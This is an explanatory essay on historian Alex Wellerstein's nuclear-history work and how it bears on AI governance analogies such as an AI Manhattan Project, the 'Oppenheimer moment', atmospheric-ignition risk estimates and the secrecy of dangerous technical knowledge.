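# Alex Wellerstein on nuclear history and its analogies for AI governance

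## Who is Alex Wellerstein, and what has he said about AI?

Alex Wellerstein is an American historian of science who studies how the United States built nuclear weapons, how its government tried to keep the knowledge behind them secret, and who got to decide whether to use them. He teaches at the Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey. Outside his field, people mostly know him for NUKEMAP, a website where anyone can simulate a nuclear explosion over a city and see how far the damage would reach.

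Arguments about AI policy draw heavily on nuclear history since the 1940s, which Wellerstein has spent more than twenty years researching. Some people want a new Manhattan Project, modelled on the secret programme, run by the US Army from 1942, that built the first atomic bombs, to reach very capable AI before a rival country does. Others want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 and inspects civilian nuclear material and facilities. People also disagree about whether companies should guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief could copy as a file) the way governments guard bomb designs. Wellerstein seems to have said very little about AI itself, so people who draw lessons for AI from his work are nearly always making their own inferences.

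### Career, books and websites

According to his CV of February 2026, Wellerstein earned a history degree at Berkeley in 2002, writing two undergraduate theses, one on compulsory sterilisation in California and one on the university's part in nuclear weapons. He then took a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard, where he finished his dissertation in 2010 on nuclear secrecy in the United States from 1939 to 2008. He spent a year at the Harvard Kennedy School and three years as a historian at the American Institute of Physics (AIP) before moving to Stevens in 2014. He got tenure there in 2021 and ran the programme in science and technology studies from 2020 to 2024. At the time of the CV, he was a visiting researcher at Sciences Po in Paris for the 2025–26 academic year, and he listed Stevens as his continuing post.

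The dissertation grew into his first book, *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of how the United States built a system for keeping nuclear knowledge secret and how that system affected science and politics. The title is the legal category Congress created for secret nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. His second book, *The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025), is about President Harry Truman. Wellerstein argues that Truman knew much less about the atomic bombings in advance than historians have supposed, and that he afterwards insisted on keeping the weapon under the president's control.

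Much of Wellerstein's work has appeared outside books. In 2011 he started a blog, also called *Restricted Data*, where he writes up archival finds for general readers and academics. It has had more than five million page views. NUKEMAP followed in 2012, while he was at the AIP, and has had more than sixty million. Museums in New York, Berlin and Madrid have a touchscreen version. In *Announcing DOOMSDAY MACHINES* (2024), he introduced a second blog, on how people have imagined the end of the world and what comes after. Some of its posts are about novels, films and games. Others, under the heading "Interesting Times", are about things governments meant seriously, such as nuclear war plans. In *Doomsday Machines*, his description of the blog, he allows that these may be "imaginary" too. He has also been making a video game, *Oregon Road '83*, about surviving after a full-scale nuclear war.

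### How he reasons

The best short account of Wellerstein's method is *Q&A* (Thomas, 2026), an email interview with the historian William Thomas of the AIP. Thomas asked how Wellerstein had come to doubt that Truman received a detailed briefing on how the bomb would be used, since most people would assume that a president must have had one.

Wellerstein's answer starts from how historians of science think about knowledge. His stock example comes from Thomas Kuhn, the author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, who asked exactly when chemists discovered oxygen. Kuhn concluded that the discovery was spread over a period in which various people half-understood what they had, and that it looks like a single event only to those who already know the outcome. Wellerstein thinks a great deal of knowledge works like this. Diplomatic historians, in his view, tend instead to treat a person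 as either knowing a thing or not knowing it.

Suppose a document shows that President Truman discussed the atomic bomb with his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. A historian who treats knowledge as all-or-nothing will be inclined to conclude that Truman knew, whereas Wellerstein asks what Truman took the conversation to mean. In his journal at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein came to read this as an accurate record of what Truman believed he and Stimson had settled after a conversation about sparing the city of Kyoto, though it can also be read as Truman misleading posterity or himself.

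After taking that step, Wellerstein went back over every documented exchange Truman had about the bomb, without assuming there were others. He found no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the final order for the atomic strikes. Most historians assume somebody must have shown it to him. Wellerstein suspects they have filled gaps in the record with what makes sense in retrospect. He notes that Stimson and General George Marshall, who approved the order, would not necessarily have thought the president wanted or needed to see it.

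A missing document is poor evidence that a conversation never happened, especially in wartime and among people who were careful about what they wrote down. Wellerstein partly concedes this weakness, granting that some exchanges undoubtedly left no trace. His argument therefore also depends on the surviving documents and on whether Truman's words and actions make more sense if Truman had misunderstood. Wellerstein calls his conclusions interpretations, says he tries to flag where he is making a leap, and doesn't expect a final word on any of it.

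The other half of his method is checking sources. He prefers to work out a story from the original documents before reading what other historians made of it. When he can't do that, as with the Korean War, where the archives are vast and he had little experience with them, he uses other people's books mainly to find the documents. He then tries to check every quotation against its source. He is particularly wary of pioneering works from the 1980s and 1990s, which were written when the papers were newly open and there was much less context for them. He told Thomas that later writers have often cited and re-cited these books without checking the sources.

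Most nuclear analogies for AI are stories re-cited in this way. Few of the people who invoke the Manhattan Project have looked at its records, and there is no reason they should have. But this means an analogy can fail even before it is applied to AI, because its nuclear history is wrong.

### An example: atomic bombs before fission

In an April 2026 post in *Doomsday Machines*, Wellerstein (2026) applied the same habits to a question closer to technology policy, tracing the idea of an "atomic bomb" back to before anyone knew how to make one. H. G. Wells used the phrase in *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which airmen drop lumps of an invented element, Carolinum, that go on exploding for weeks. Wells got his physics from Frederick Soddy, a chemist who gave popular lectures on radioactivity. Soddy told his audience that a bottle holding a pound of uranium oxide contained as much energy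 as nine hundred tons of coal, if someone could release it. He did not mention weapons, and the idea of using this energy in a bomb seems to have been Wells's own.

The idea then spread. In 1922 newspapers around the world ran a warning from an unnamed English scientist that the first nation to learn the secret could wipe out all the others in a quarter of an hour. Wellerstein tried to identify the scientist but couldn't. In 1924 Winston Churchill, who claimed to have read all of Wells's books, wondered in a magazine article whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township. Wellerstein doubts that the article had much effect on the public, but he cites it to show that talk of science-fiction weapons had reached people who would soon be running governments. Churchill, Roosevelt and Hitler all came to believe in scientific "wonder weapons", which helps explain why each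 of their governments was willing, to different degrees, to spend money on atomic research.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before the discovery of fission. He had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* the year before. When he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he wanted it kept secret, and he later said that he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. Wellerstein notes that the neutron chain reaction was Szilard's own idea and that Carolinum, the novel's fictional element, was no technical help to anyone. But the novel described what such a thing would do to the world if it were possible, and Wellerstein thinks this is why Szilard's first impulse was secrecy.

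The evidence for this last link is Szilard's recollection, which is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but the broader claim doesn't depend on it. When the United States announced in 1945 that it had an atomic bomb, people immediately understood that it was enormously powerful, and they could only have known that from decades of stories and newspaper articles. AI also has a long history in fiction, but Wellerstein does not draw this parallel in the post, which is entirely about nuclear weapons.

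### What he has said about AI

Wellerstein seems to have published no essay or article on AI policy. None of the books, articles, reviews and talks on his CV has artificial intelligence in its title. He gives many interviews to podcasts, newspapers and television, and may well have mentioned AI in passing in one of them. But no known statement of his takes a position on, say, an AI treaty, the release of model weights, or a government project to build advanced AI.

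Two invited lectures come closer to AI, at least by their audiences. In February 2017 he gave "Secrecy and the Control of Science and Technology: Lessons from History and Sociology" at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre that worked on threats to human survival, including AI. On 15 June 2023 he gave "Controlling Sensitive Technology: Lessons from the History of 20th-century Science and Technology" at the summer study of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on technical questions and often work with classified material. He also gave a talk at a National Academies workshop in September 2019 on the lessons of nuclear history for governing science and technology.

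Wellerstein gives only the title, host and date of each talk, which isn't enough to establish whether he discussed AI. The JASON lecture came about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, so someone in the room probably had AI in mind. But "sensitive technology" fits biotechnology or cryptography just as well, and the Oxford institute worried about engineered diseases too. His earlier talks are probably a better guide to what he discussed. In 2011 he spoke on the classification of dual-use science, meaning research with both civilian and military applications, using the early history of laser fusion as his case. In 2012 he presented a framework for thinking about scientific secrecy and the spread of weapons, and in 2015 a paper on how "information control regimes" work in practice. So by 2017 he was already thinking about secrecy beyond the bomb.

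Wellerstein comes closest to commenting on AI in a *Doomsday Machines* post about "The Machine Stops", E. M. Forster's 1909 story in which people live alone in underground cells and a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need until it breaks down. He had written the post by 2 September 2026, when the blogger Jim Nielsen quoted a paragraph of it in *Rage against the Machines* (Nielsen, 2026). In that paragraph, Wellerstein writes as a humanist at a time of "the most profound disrespect to humanistic endeavor", which he says comes from business, government, university administrators and the centres of science and technology. He worries more about a confinement of the mind, similar to Plato's cave, than about people literally moving underground, and he accuses rich and powerful people of telling "pleasant lies about how happy we'll all be" once we accept it.

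Many readers in 2026 will take this paragraph to be about generative AI, and they may be right, but it never names the technology, and its targets are wider than the AI companies. Even if it is about AI, his complaint concerns art, thought and the standing of the humanities, not weapons, accidents or loss of control. It therefore doesn't show what he thinks about the proposals that draw on nuclear history.

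Wellerstein also attended a conference in Chicago where nuclear experts and Nobel laureates discussed AI alongside nuclear weapons. One of its recommendations amounted to keeping a human in the loop, which means not leaving a decision to a machine. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, at the closing concert he read out a speech that the American general George Lee Butler had given to an anti-nuclear group in 1999, two decades before the current debate over AI.

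The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on both AI risk and nuclear war, has funded some of Wellerstein's nuclear-effects tools. It gave $20,000 in 2016 for estimates of how cities would burn after a nuclear attack, and $145,000 for 2023–25 for two projects called OpenSIOP and TARGETMAP. (The SIOP, or Single Integrated Operational Plan, was the American plan for general nuclear war.) Together, these grants make up about 17 per cent of the $969,000 in research funding that he reports. The Carnegie Corporation of New York has given $700,000 in two grants. The institute's grants were both for nuclear work and don't show whether he agrees with it on AI.

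Wellerstein's writing that bears most directly on a present-day AI proposal is a 2013 essay, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, which predates the calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. By then, a Google alert was showing him calls for a "new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for cancer, AIDS or solar power. Wellerstein (2013) called the original a "near-miraculous achievement" but objected to its use as a general model for applied science.

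## What do the Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer's story teach about building AI?

People who call for a new Manhattan Project usually mean that a government should spend a lot of money on something quickly. In a 2013 essay, Wellerstein asked what they would be calling for if they meant it literally. The essay never mentions AI, but it describes the original project in enough detail to compare it with the AI projects that now use the name.

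### What the original was like

Wellerstein calls the Manhattan Project a collaboration between the military, civilian government, industry and academic scientists, in which the science was an essential but small part. By his figures, about 80 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants made enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's staff designed the bombs, although most people picture the project as the physicists there. A single uranium plant at Oak Ridge cost $512 million, nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what they were making.

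Wellerstein argues that secrecy affected everything else. Nobody publicly campaigned for an American atomic bomb, and the project's security officers would have contacted anyone who argued for it in a newspaper. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote privately to President Roosevelt in 1939, and Roosevelt set up a small committee. After a few slow years, encouraging British calculations led well-connected insiders to expand the work and hand it to the Army.

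The project also shut out Congress. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that "it would be ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the budget before an appropriations committee. The early money came instead from the president's discretionary funds. Members of Congress who asked about the spending, including Senator Harry Truman, were scolded. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the House floor unless someone told him the secret, but he backed down. Eventually the project told a few politicians, whose job was to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

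Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, and the budget grew unopposed because so few people could see the accounts. The spending may well have been a sensible price for speed. The Army built three kinds of uranium plant at Oak Ridge at the same time because nobody could be sure which would work best. But Congress never got to consider whether the speed was worth the money.

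The purpose changed as well. The scientists started because they feared Germany was building a bomb, and they wanted one to deter Hitler from using his. The people in charge later came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target moved from Germany to Japan. Some of the project's scientists in Chicago tried and failed to start a discussion about this. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy. There was also little planning for the years after the war, and Wellerstein thinks this is partly why American leaders ended the war believing their monopoly would last.

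Wellerstein concludes that the Manhattan Project is a bad model for ordinary applied science and suggests the Human Genome Project as one alternative. But he allows an exception for an existential threat comparable to the one people feared from a Nazi atomic bomb.

### The AI versions

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of nearly everything else a supplier has to deliver.

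Unlike most calls for an AI Manhattan Project, the commission's proposal resembles the original in its reliance on companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with companies, as he said the Manhattan Project had. Wellerstein's account supports him on the importance of industry. But the commission made its proposal in a public report and asked Congress to pay, whereas Roosevelt and Bush did the opposite. Even if the project became secret later, China would know it existed.

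The bigger difference is that the Manhattan Project had a clearly defined goal. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), by Martin, a historian, and Halina, a philosopher of science, points out that physicists had worked out nearly all the necessary nuclear physics before the project started. The remaining engineering problem was hard but well defined, and everyone on the project knew they had solved it after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in July 1945. AGI has no such agreed test. Some of the paper's other contrasts are now outdated, including the claim that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget. But the lack of a clear finish still matters for a programme whose stated purpose is to win a race.

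The US Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, has used the name more loosely. Grover (2025) reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, praised the original project in Albuquerque in February 2025 for ending the war early and saving American lives, and called AI a second one. Three days later at Oak Ridge, WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, recorded him saying "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2" and that America had to win this race too.

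That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years by connecting the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories, their supercomputers and AI. Wright again mentioned the Manhattan Project, this time alongside Apollo, in the department's launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

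Genesis has little in common with what Wellerstein describes. It costs about $5 billion, spread over several agencies (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026), while Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. Such conversions vary a lot, and Wellerstein prefers the higher ones because the project was mostly construction and "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods" (*Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, 2011). In July 2026, the department chose 278 Genesis projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (*美国正式启动创世纪计划*, 2026).

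People also argue about the budget in public. In November 2026, Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, had to answer reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The mission's closest link to the bomb is its work, since seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to *Trump’s Genesis Mission is putting AI to work on nuclear weapons* (Scoles, 2026).

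### Do the proponents have an answer?

One reply is that "Manhattan Project" is just shorthand for scale and urgency, that nobody is proposing to deceive Congress or bomb a city, and that a historian who objects to the rest is taking a figure of speech too seriously. This seems mostly right for Genesis, which looks more like the Human Genome Project, with government laboratories, universities and companies building shared tools. Wellerstein would probably object to its name.

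The name can still mislead. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that people choose historical comparisons with comforting endings, and so talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. Wright's version has this fault, because he wants to win the race as America won the last one. But Germany never committed the people or money to a serious bomb programme, so the United States had no competitor for most of the war.

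The other reply is that Wellerstein's exception now applies. Someone who expects AGI to give its owner lasting military superiority can reasonably say that a Chinese lead would be as frightening as a Nazi bomb. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Wellerstein has not said whether AI meets his test, and the essay doesn't explain how to measure a threat.

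The German case supports Kuiken up to a point. Germany had been the centre of modern physics, the Allies couldn't see what its scientists were doing, and it would have been reckless to assume they were doing nothing. The fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable, even though it was wrong. But the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Proponents who use the exception should say beforehand what evidence about China would make them stop.

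Stopping might also be harder this time. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Investors, lenders and a large part of the American economy depend on AI companies, so a government that changed its mind about the threat would face pressure from outside the project as well as inside it to continue.

The exception has a further problem. A Nazi bomb was frightening because of who would have had it, and getting one first offered some protection. Many people who worry about AI fear that its makers, in whatever country, will lose control of it, and being first doesn't protect against that. When Axios asked Kuiken about this, he said that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one, which doesn't answer the worry. The Manhattan Project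 faced one possible danger of this kind, and its physicists dealt with it through a calculation.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the bomb, worried that it might get hot enough to fuse the nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. The fusion would release energy and heat the nearby air, which might then fuse as well, and so on around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Hans Bethe, who became the head of theory at Los Alamos, later said that he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

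Such a fire can spread only if the burning air produces energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen is a poor fuel because each nucleus has seven protons, so two of them repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance, and they fuse only at enormous temperatures. Air that hot also loses energy very fast, largely because its electrons give off radiation that escapes from the hot region, so it cools before it can ignite the air around it.

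Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946 in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They identified nitrogen fusing with nitrogen as the only reaction with any real chance of igniting the atmosphere. Even when they assumed that the reaction started more easily than anyone expected and that the bomb was hotter than it was likely to be, they calculated that the reaction would lose more energy than it produced.

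On his blog, Wellerstein draws attention to the end of the report, which was written a year after Trinity. It concludes that some other, less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Wellerstein doesn't know how closely the report follows the physicists' reasoning before the test, and he finds it hard to say how seriously they took the danger. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it just before the test. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw a flash so much longer than he expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

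Wellerstein has no doubt about the physics. Weapons designers soon found that a large fusion reaction is hard to start even on purpose, with the right fuel in the right arrangement, so one is very unlikely to start by accident in ordinary air. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of twenty million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

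A figure of "three parts in a million" for the chance of igniting the atmosphere has circulated since well before 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. So the story is poor evidence that scientists once gambled with the world at known odds. It is also poor evidence that fears of catastrophe from new technology are silly, since physics specific to hot air settled this one.

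No comparable calculation exists for AI. Teller worried about one mechanism, and physicists already understood the forces involved well enough to put a limit on it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape human control, and there may be many ways it could happen. Experts do give probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but these are personal judgements. Developers also test their models, and sometimes argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm. That argument is probably the nearest equivalent, but it holds only until someone trains a more capable model, while the argument in LA-602 covered any bomb foreseeable at the time.

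Fallout, a less famous hazard, may be a better guide. In April 2026 Wellerstein commented for AIP (2026) on a 1960 interview in which Oppenheimer described how the project came to study it. Joseph Hirschfelder, a physical chemist who didn't have a central role, realised that there would be radioactive fallout, predicted it and got people ready to measure it. Oppenheimer said this was something "for which no one had any responsibility". Wellerstein took this as a sign of how idiosyncratic the work on the bomb could be. He didn't mention AI, but the story suggests asking whether anyone at an AI laboratory has the job of looking for dangers that it hasn't already identified.

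### The film and the "Oppenheimer moment"

Many people know about atmospheric ignition from Christopher Nolan's 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, in which Oppenheimer tells General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, that the chance of it is "near zero". The film also gave people in AI the phrase "Oppenheimer moment". Nolan said that AI scientists had told him they were having one, meaning that they feared what their creation could do, and he called the story a cautionary tale. Gardels quotes him in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* and adds that some people already compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Oppenheimer.

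*Fact, Fiction, and the Father of the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2023), a review of Nolan's film for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, does not mention AI. Wellerstein liked the film more than he had expected. He had worried that Nolan would turn Oppenheimer into a weeping martyr, but he found the character insecure, showy and sometimes cruel, and Nolan seems to think him important without liking him much. Many of the lines come from historical documents, and one includes words that the government kept blacked out until 2015.

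Other scenes rest on weak sources. The speech that Oppenheimer gives to a cheering crowd after Hiroshima comes from one scientist, Samuel Cohen, who wrote it down decades later and whom Wellerstein considers a bit of a fabulist. The scene in which Truman calls Oppenheimer a "crybaby" comes largely from stories that Truman told afterwards to show how irritating scientists could be. People still draw lessons from it. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opens with this scene, including Truman's line that people care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. But Wellerstein says in his interview with Thomas that Truman didn't know beforehand that there would be a second bomb.

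Wellerstein's most serious objection is to the film's suggestion that the government used Oppenheimer for his technical skill and then pushed him aside. Oppenheimer helped decide how to use the bombs, and he endorsed dropping them on "urban areas" without warning. After Trinity, he proposed a design change that would have made more bombs available to drop on Japan, but Groves rejected it for the first bombs. Oppenheimer remained very influential after the war, although he didn't always get his way, and Wellerstein doesn't think he was sidelined before Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953.

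Wellerstein's account changes what an "Oppenheimer moment" would be. In the film, a scientist builds something terrible, loses control of it to politicians and suffers for it. An AI researcher who sees himself in that story can feel that the important decisions belong to somebody else. In Wellerstein's review, Oppenheimer helped make those decisions. He was deeply distressed after the war, but Wellerstein thinks he was worried about the next war rather than Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that he hoped the bombings would make that war impossible.

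Klare (2025), writing in *The Nation*, uses the phrase differently, to mean the decision to speed up work on the bomb in the summer of 1945, when Germany was already beaten. He probably gives Oppenheimer and Los Alamos too much of the responsibility, since the people who set wartime policy were mostly in Washington. But his version fits the history better than Nolan's because it places the moment before the bombs fell, when the people building them could have asked whether the original reason for the work still held.

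## Can dangerous technical knowledge be kept secret?

Physicists started nuclear secrecy three years before the Army had a bomb project, though people tend to blame the Army for it. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked scientists outside Germany to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions, so that physicists working for the Nazis would not think about them. Some objected that this violated scientific freedom, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Self-censorship became more common as the war spread. After researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium in December 1940, they sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

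Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* traces how this informal restraint among a few physicists became a permanent part of the American government. He argues that nuclear secrecy came from particular decisions, though people often treat it as an automatic result of the weapons, and that its purpose kept changing. At various times officials wanted to keep Nazi scientists from thinking about chain reactions, stop Congress from closing the Manhattan Project, surprise Japan, stay ahead of the Soviet Union and hinder terrorists. He describes the book this way in his reply to four reviews of it, in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023).

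### From self-censorship to law

The Army added fences, background checks, code names, press censorship and deliberate misinformation. It also compartmentalised the work, telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. Oppenheimer told General Groves that this would hold back the science, and Groves let the senior scientists at Los Alamos discuss their problems across departments. Even so, Wellerstein guesses that only perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon, according to Shapin's *Loose Talk* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's book.

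Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it in translation. Officials reasoned that foreign scientists already knew what was in it, would soon find out, or didn't need it to build a bomb. Wellerstein points out that Smyth concentrated on administration and basic physics and said much less about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. This protected the technical details most useful to a rival, but it also encouraged people to think of the bomb as the work of a few physicists.

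Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country could face life in prison or execution. Wellerstein told D’Agostino (2021) that probably about three people wrote this clause and people today should feel free to rethink it.

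### How born secret works

Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official decides that it needs protecting and marks the document. But anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides to release it, even if the person who thought of it never worked for the government. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal in 1979, government lawyers argued that the rule exists because Congress did not want sensitive information to get out before officials could assess it.

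The rule is awkward to enforce, though the worry behind it is sensible, since a discovery can be dangerous before any official has heard of it. After the war, physicists with no connection to the bomb project wrote articles with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb". If the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army, censored an article, it confirmed that the author had got something right, but if it approved one, it seemed to vouch for the contents, so its standard answer became "no comment". Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the government's power to classify privately produced information "constitutionally questionable" and dates its most recent use to 2001.

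### Was there an atomic secret?

Many of the politicians who passed the Act believed that other countries could build a bomb only if America's secret got out. Scientists had told them there was no such secret, because the bomb depended on facts of nature that any competent country could discover.

Wellerstein sides with the scientists. A country that wants a bomb needs some information that can be written down, but it also needs people with the skill to use it, uranium, and enormous factories. He told D'Agostino that if somebody handed him plutonium and said he could use chemistry to change its form, he would probably kill himself trying, because he hasn't studied chemistry since high school. Materials are also easier to watch than ideas. He writes in the book that "Facts and plans both transmit easily and are concealed easily", while thousands of tons of uranium ore are not easy to move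 or hide. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed international control on this basis, but the Atomic Energy Act emphasized guarding knowledge.

### A company that had a secret idea

In the late 1960s, the AEC had to decide what to do when a private company's own research fell under the Act. Keith Brueckner, a physicist in San Diego, had consulted at Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1968 the AEC sent him to a conference in the Soviet Union, where researchers were discussing heating fusion fuel with lasers. He then calculated that a laser could also crush a small pellet of the fuel, which might make fusion a practical source of power. He took the idea to Keeve Siegel, an entrepreneur whose company, KMS Industries, was willing to fund the work.

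When Brueckner told the government about the idea in October 1969, officials ordered him and Siegel to stop work immediately because it was too close to the hydrogen bomb, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015). John Nuckolls, a physicist at the government's Livermore weapons laboratory, had also been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960, and officials suspected Brueckner of making money from what he had learned as a government contractor.

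In Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner recalled that he hadn't known about Livermore's work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had probably influenced his early designs. Even Brueckner would find it hard to say exactly where the idea came from. The answer mattered for deciding who deserved the credit, but under the born secret doctrine the idea was classified either way.

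The AEC eventually let the company continue under security rules, and KMS Fusion, the new subsidiary, hired about forty scientists. But officials still threatened Brueckner with jail, and Siegel complained to newspapers that the government was silencing him. In 1972, the AEC let Nuckolls speak about laser fusion in public and publish a paper in *Nature*, and KMS lost much of its lead as a result. Brueckner was upset to see someone else print things he had been forbidden to say. The AEC could hardly have looked impartial, since it paid for Livermore's research and also decided what Livermore's private competitor could publish.

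Secrecy did not ruin the company, though. KMS announced in May 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons, but its early calculations had underestimated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left that year, and Siegel died in 1975 after having a stroke while testifying to Congress. Brueckner told Wellerstein that the AEC had been fair and had delayed him by only a few months, but Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression.

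In a talk that Scienceline reported, Wellerstein himself concluded that a government can't easily keep a technology secret while encouraging companies to develop it, and said that knowledge "walks around with people."

### The *Progressive* case

The hydrogen bomb came closer than the atomic bomb to having a single secret. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out its basic design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel. The idea could fit on a napkin. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* describes how Howard Morland, a young journalist and Vietnam veteran, set out to discover the design because he thought secrecy made citizens leave nuclear policy to experts. He spent two years reading encyclopaedias and other public sources, talking to former laboratory staff, and trying out ideas on physicists who had no classified information. When he arranged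 to publish the result in *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, the government went to court.

In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The judge, Warren (1979), accepted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because doing so would take a large industry and very good scientists. But he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an oversight that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

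Warren's decision also depended on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The argument is serious, and people make similar ones about AI, but it could justify censoring almost anything connected with a sufficiently terrible weapon, however little the publication added to the danger.

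The government dropped its case within about six months, after officials accidentally released classified material and a college newspaper printed a different account of the design. No higher court had ruled on the born secret doctrine. The article appeared in November. Reporters were bored when Morland explained the design to them.

Wellerstein notes that no new country acquired hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. He concludes that information was not the main obstacle. This record is fairly weak evidence against the judge's fear, because a country needed working fission bombs before it could use what Morland had found, and few countries had them.

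### What did secrecy achieve?

Wartime secrecy helped the United States surprise Japan, but it failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British, gave Soviet intelligence a great deal of information about the bomb's design. Wellerstein says Soviet scientists used it to coordinate their research and check their results, not as a blueprint. They still had to build the factories, and even where they had full American details, they had to test their own solder and epoxies, which were different from the American ones. Fuchs may well have saved them time, but Shapin thinks they could have produced the science without him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

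Britain, France and China had also built the bomb by 1964. According to Wellerstein, politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage, rather than access to written secrets, usually explain why a country got the bomb or failed to. Pakistan fits this explanation less well. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan brought home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the Netherlands, where he had worked. Pakistan still needed imported parts and years of work, but the designs clearly helped.

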